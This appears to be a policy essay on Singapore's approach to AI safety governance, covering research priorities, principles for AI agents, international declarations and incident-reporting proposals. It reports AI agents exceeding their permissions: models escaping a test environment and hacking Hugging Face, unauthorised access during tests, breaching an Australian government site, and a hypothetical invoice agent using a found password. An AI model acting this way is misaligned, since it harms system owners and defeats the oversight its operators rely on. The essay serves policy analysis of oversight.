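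Models have become somewhat harder to tamper with. The best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge now withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining, compared with a few dozen in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies. In one experiment, researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, which made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as models treated after training. But Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which leaves less time to find better methods.

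### The companion report on agents

The companion report collects what developers and governments already do about the risks of AI agents and groups these practices under ten principles. The principles include recording what each agent did and on whose behalf, testing agents before deployment, being able to stop them, and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

The most widely supported principle is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that only has to summarise a folder of documents, for instance, shouldn't be able to delete them or send them anywhere. Anthropic recommends isolating both an agent's files and its network connection, because a hijacked agent could use one to escape the limits on the other. American, Chinese and Singaporean guidance all support the principle. In their companion report, Bengio and colleagues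 cite IMDA's agentic framework alongside the others, which brings Singapore's guidance to developers' attention. However, they say the leading labs arrived at such isolation independently, so the report isn't evidence that the labs took the idea from Singapore.

It is more useful on human approval. IMDA's framework recommends requiring approval for some actions, such as irreversible ones. Anthropic and Perplexity warn that people who see many confirmation requests start to accept them without looking, so a company that follows IMDA's advice by requiring approval for every action could end up with less real oversight. Microsoft would ask people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest matching supervision to the risk and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable.

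The companion report covers agents that are faulty, misused or under attack. It leaves out agents that work as built but effectively pursue the wrong goal, the case that worries many alignment researchers most. It also gives little advice on groups of interacting agents, a subject that Teo, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, had expected to come up at the exchange. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory, which seems right.

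### What a list of priorities can do

The Singapore Consensus provides no funding and binds nobody. It could still help a funder choose between proposals, or give a researcher inside a company an argument for a project that managers might otherwise drop. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI website, IMDA representatives present it as a research roadmap and a common language for governments. This is the host's description of the report's purpose, and it doesn't show that anyone has followed it.

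A funder might find the list too long, since the 2025 edition covers so much of technical safety research that almost any proposal in the field would fit somewhere. The 2026 edition helps by picking out the most urgent work under seven policy subjects, such as cyberattacks and child safety. But Bengio and colleagues admit that contributors disagree about how to rank the problems, even though the report is about priorities.

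Several later activities fit the report, but it is unclear whether they resulted from it. Teo announced the accreditation scheme for AI testers on the first day of the 2026 exchange, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. Song and colleagues had called for independent audits a year earlier, but Singapore's 2024 framework had already proposed accrediting testers, so the scheme might well exist without the Consensus. The data-leak test with South Korea also matches the report's priorities, as does a 2026 challenge in which participants from 14 countries looked for leaks in English and regional languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute presents both as work on data leakage, which companies would worry about even without the Consensus.

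Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub organised a workshop, with IMDA's support, to discuss what was working in the Singapore Consensus's 2025 priorities and what was missing. The workshop and the report's second edition both follow directly from the first edition. They show that the report keeps discussion going, including between Chinese and American researchers, but not that anyone has redirected money or staff.

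Influence on frontier developers is even harder to detect, because the list draws partly on their own research agendas. A developer that works on a listed problem may just be following its own plans. A grant programme that cited the report as a reason, or a company that moved researchers because of it, would be much better evidence than a match between topics.

The word "consensus" is also open to criticism. The contributors came from at most 13 countries and wrote in English. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI and mostly have no part in the discussion. They reply that agreement among the contributors was high. That is a fair defence if the report is read as what some experts think, and agreement between people who work for competitors is worth having. But it would not justify a government citing the report as the world's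 view of AI risk.

Both editions leave out research on AI policy, which Song and colleagues defend by saying that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Bengio and colleagues doubt that a lack of research is the main obstacle. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies act. For sexual abuse images made with AI, the science is fairly mature, so a better list of research priorities would do little to help. The main problem is getting companies to adopt common safeguards that users can't easily remove.

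Teo has mentioned insurance schemes and other incentives for model developers, but said there was "no easy landing point just yet". Bengio and colleagues want policymakers to set up reporting systems through which frontier developers would disclose more about their models and the incidents they cause. The scientists who met in Singapore would need governments to make this disclosure mandatory.

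## Why does Singapore now support international rules for frontier AI?

Singapore's AI diplomacy began with voluntary guidance that other governments could copy. In February 2024 the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), meeting in Singapore, endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The guide has four parts, a structure taken from the 2020 edition of Singapore's first framework: internal oversight, human involvement in decisions, management of data and models, and communication with the people affected.

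ASEAN's AI guide copies Singapore's method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. A company estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. A person should make the final decision in a medical diagnosis, but an online shop's system can recommend products without supervision. When ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in 2025, it used the nine headings of Singapore's 2024 framework.

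Other governments had copied Singapore here, but the guide is voluntary and is written mostly for companies that use AI. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has said that rules have no practical effect unless agencies enforce them, and that ASEAN needs institutions to sustain AI governance.

In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States, which collects small countries' experience of adopting and governing AI with few resources. It was developed through the Forum of Small States, a group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992. The forum's members have little influence over frontier developers, but they number more than 100, over half the UN's membership, which would matter in a treaty negotiation.

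As late as July 2026, Teo was not asking for a treaty. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Teo spoke about infrastructure, data, skills and public trust, and compared good AI policy to patiently tending a garden (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (Teo, 2026)). Teo mentioned common rules only for moving data between ASEAN countries. On AI itself, Teo cited Singapore's work with international standards bodies on how to test generative AI. Others there were already asking for more. In a United Nations transcript, a co-chair recalls that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems.

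### From aviation safety to the Finland and Norway declaration

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and in September Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests. In June, an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later.

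By then, some developers were themselves asking for restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Teo responded on 17 September by comparing AI to civil aviation. Thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports operate. Without them, Teo said, neither passengers nor crew would board. Teo expected AI to need "similar set-ups" in time.

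The comparison with aviation suits Singapore, which makes no airliners but has a say in the UN body that sets international aviation standards. It is also a demanding comparison, because governments enforce those standards. As Singapore's own contribution, however, Teo listed existing programmes such as AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the governance frameworks.

Four days later came a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed it alongside leaders of 19 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

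- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

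Press reports made the declaration sound stronger than it was. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, writes that the declaration seeks binding international oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, but the signatories don't say who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that skipped it. The wording could refer to a legal requirement or to a company's own policy. Still, the signatories were asking for more than Singapore's 2024 framework had, which was voluntary and did not propose an international body to verify anything.

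Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy at MDDI, gave a more modest version on 24 September, at a forum run by an organisation that promotes ties between Singapore and China. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that the point "is not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". He wanted countries to agree on a few practical matters. They would measure dangerous abilities more consistently, especially in cyberattacks and biology, and agree on the level of ability at which extra safeguards should begin, such as limits on who can use a model and which tools it can reach. They would also share information about serious failures, through channels that stay open "even when competition is intense".

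Under this scheme, two countries could respond to the same test result with different laws. One might require a licence, while the other relies on a promise from the developer. That makes agreement easier, but it could leave a dangerous model under weak safeguards in its developer's home country.

### The idea of a framework convention

Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan raised the possibility of a treaty in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September. According to Garekar, he wanted countries to consider every option, and one that he named was a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He offered no draft, list of duties or timetable, although the headlines called this a proposal.

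A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Garekar mentions the UN climate convention of 1992 as the model. It gave members a common goal and regular conferences, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding emission targets for richer countries. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. The ozone treaties went better. Countries agreed on a framework in 1985 and, two years later, on limits for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

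For AI, the first treaty might commit members to exchange incident reports and create a body to compare test methods. A later protocol might require independent tests of any model above a certain capability. Countries could begin before they agree on the hardest questions, such as where to set the threshold and who may inspect a developer. But they might never agree on the later protocol, or might adopt it without the countries that matter most. The Council of Europe already opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

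Balakrishnan also said that the world might need an institution to do for AI some of what two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), do for their fields. The ITU sets technical standards for networks. It would be much easier to imitate than the IAEA, because companies want their equipment to work together. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but the five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to open. An AI agency with similar rules would supervise other countries but let the leading AI countries decide what it could inspect.

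He rejected a pause, saying it was too late to call for one given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. This puts Singapore between the developers calling for a slowdown and the US government, which opposed one.

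### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Wong made the most practical suggestion, an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, on 28 October. He was speaking at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted to follow up the declaration, which 22 countries had joined by then. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his argument that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, but governments and businesses that use the models run into failures too. Some of these are near misses, in which something goes badly wrong but does no harm. Existing reporting rules may not cover them, and other users never hear about them.

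Suppose an AI agent that handles invoices for a Singaporean shipping company finds a password in a shared folder. It uses the password to log in to a supplier's system, and an engineer cuts it off before it changes anything. Nobody has lost money or data, so the company may have no duty to report the event. Under Wong's pilot, the participating countries would first agree on categories of incident, perhaps including "unauthorised access", and on what information to share. The company could tell a Singaporean agency which model the agent ran on, what the agent was allowed to do and how the engineer noticed. Singapore would pass this to the other countries over a secure channel. If Norway and Kenya had received similar reports about the same model, officials would have reason to suspect the model rather than one company's settings, and could contact the developer.

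Pooling incident reports suits Singapore because it has many AI users, though no frontier developers, and users can report problems without a developer's permission. But they can only report what they notice. In the Australian case OpenAI discovered the breach, so a pool of government reports would have contained nothing about it until the company disclosed it. Companies may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, which is a problem for the Singapore Consensus too. Aviation partly addresses this by allowing confidential reports of near misses. American pilots, for instance, can send them to a system run by NASA, the US space agency. Wong spoke of exchanging information securely, but the report of his remarks doesn't mention confidentiality for those who supply it.

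Wong wanted to learn from the pilot "before considering a wider framework". He also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead the work and build on existing efforts rather than duplicate them. There was some risk of duplication, as another group of governments published its own text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), within two weeks.

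On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, said that Singapore would use its turn as ASEAN chair in 2027 to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). This would add shared testing to the advice in the ASEAN guide, though Lau did not announce any regional rules.

### What is under review at home

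If Singapore wants mandatory testing abroad, it might be expected to prepare something similar at home. On 2 October Teo came close to making the case for this, saying that AI companies' existing safeguards were insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) explains that malicious users can get round content filters, identity checks and pre-release tests by turning to openly available models. This is also a reason not to rely on a domestic law, since a rule for OpenAI's chatbot would not stop someone from downloading a different model.

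Four days later Teo told Parliament in a written reply that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. No government agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. The next day Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) quotes him as referring to "[regulatory] frameworks", but AsiaOne added the bracketed word. In the Business Times, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes him as referring to "these frameworks and systems", in an answer that covered both guidelines and regulations.

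An MP, Alex Yam, then asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of an incident, which was the most important question after the Australian breach. Tan Kiat How did not point to any such duty. He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility, that organisations must protect themselves, and that the government would keep reviewing whether to update incident-reporting rules.

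New legal duties are therefore possible, and they seem most likely to come through reporting rules. But ministers did not say they were drafting a duty for frontier developers. The existing reporting rules apply largely to organisations in Singapore, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so updating them might well leave OpenAI's obligations unchanged.

The government was already studying regulation in July, when another MP, Alex Yeo, asked what level of risk would lead it to regulate. MDDI (2026) answered that this depended on how people use the technology, what harm it might cause and whether existing measures work. It named no threshold and said the government would "continue to study the appropriate regulatory stance". When an MP asked in August about tighter requirements for agents, MDDI referred back to that answer. The October replies show more urgency about agents, but the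 test for making a law seems to be the same.

Other parts of the government have kept to guidance and requests. On 7 October the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, issued guidelines that hold financial firms accountable for the risks of AI they get from others. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the regulator plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance. A week after Teo's reply, the coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, asked major technology companies for full transparency and faster sharing of information. He had no law to compel them, but said they had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026).

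### A change of strategy?

Singapore may have really changed its position. Its prime minister has endorsed the word "mandatory" and the possibility of international verification, and its foreign minister has raised the idea of a treaty. None of this was in Teo's Geneva speech 11 weeks earlier. The agent incidents are the obvious explanation. They gave governments concrete cases to discuss, including one in Australia in which the victim was a government.

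Singapore's support for international AI rules can be seen as a continuation of its earlier policy as a small trading state. Such states have long preferred common rules, because the usual alternative is rules that larger countries write for themselves. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the last stage of the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, which matters a great deal to a port. Balakrishnan applied the same reasoning to AI when he said every state needs a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models or "the deepest pockets". Wong's plan to run a voluntary pilot and then consider something wider also follows the government's usual approach at home.

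The second reading explains more, mainly because it shows how Singapore can support international rules while avoiding strict duties for frontier developers at home. Singapore avoids those duties partly because developers could leave such a small market. That concern is much weaker for a rule that applies in many large markets at once. A government can consistently think that a testing requirement would be futile in Singapore alone but useful if 50 countries adopted it.

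Singapore used to promote methods that developers could adopt if they wished, but it now says publicly that some safety testing should be mandatory. Other countries' companies would do most of the complying, so the direct burden on Singapore would be small. However, Singapore also wants those companies to set up offices there, and it depends on American goodwill for chips, so it takes some risk by backing rules that Washington dislikes.

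### The United States and China

The United States and China host nearly all the developers the declaration is about, but neither signed it. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised doubts about the declaration for this reason as soon as it came out.

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that warnings about AI safety were a hoax and that he would not "stifle growth", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). He also said the United States was leading China by a lot. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

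China is friendlier to international institutions, at least in principle. It says that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But it may be less willing to accept limits on its own developers. Speaking in New York the day before his UN speech, Balakrishnan said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". If he is right, China will resist any threshold that would fix America's lead in place. Garekar mentions early efforts by the American and Chinese governments to set up a dialogue on AI safety. An agreement between them could do more than any declaration by other countries, but it would also be the kind of arrangement that small states fear, in which two powers set the rules for everyone else.

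The signatories' one source of pressure is access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already requires developers, wherever they are based, to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models they sell in the EU and to report serious incidents. If Canada, Australia and others adopted matching rules, an American company would find it costly to ignore them all. Singapore could contribute testing experience to such a group, but not much buying power.

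However, market rules work best on products, and some of the 2026 incidents happened before there was a product to sell. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, so requiring developers to test models before deployment would not have prevented the attack. The rules would have to cover how developers run internal experiments, and only the American or Chinese government can inspect most frontier developers' laboratories.
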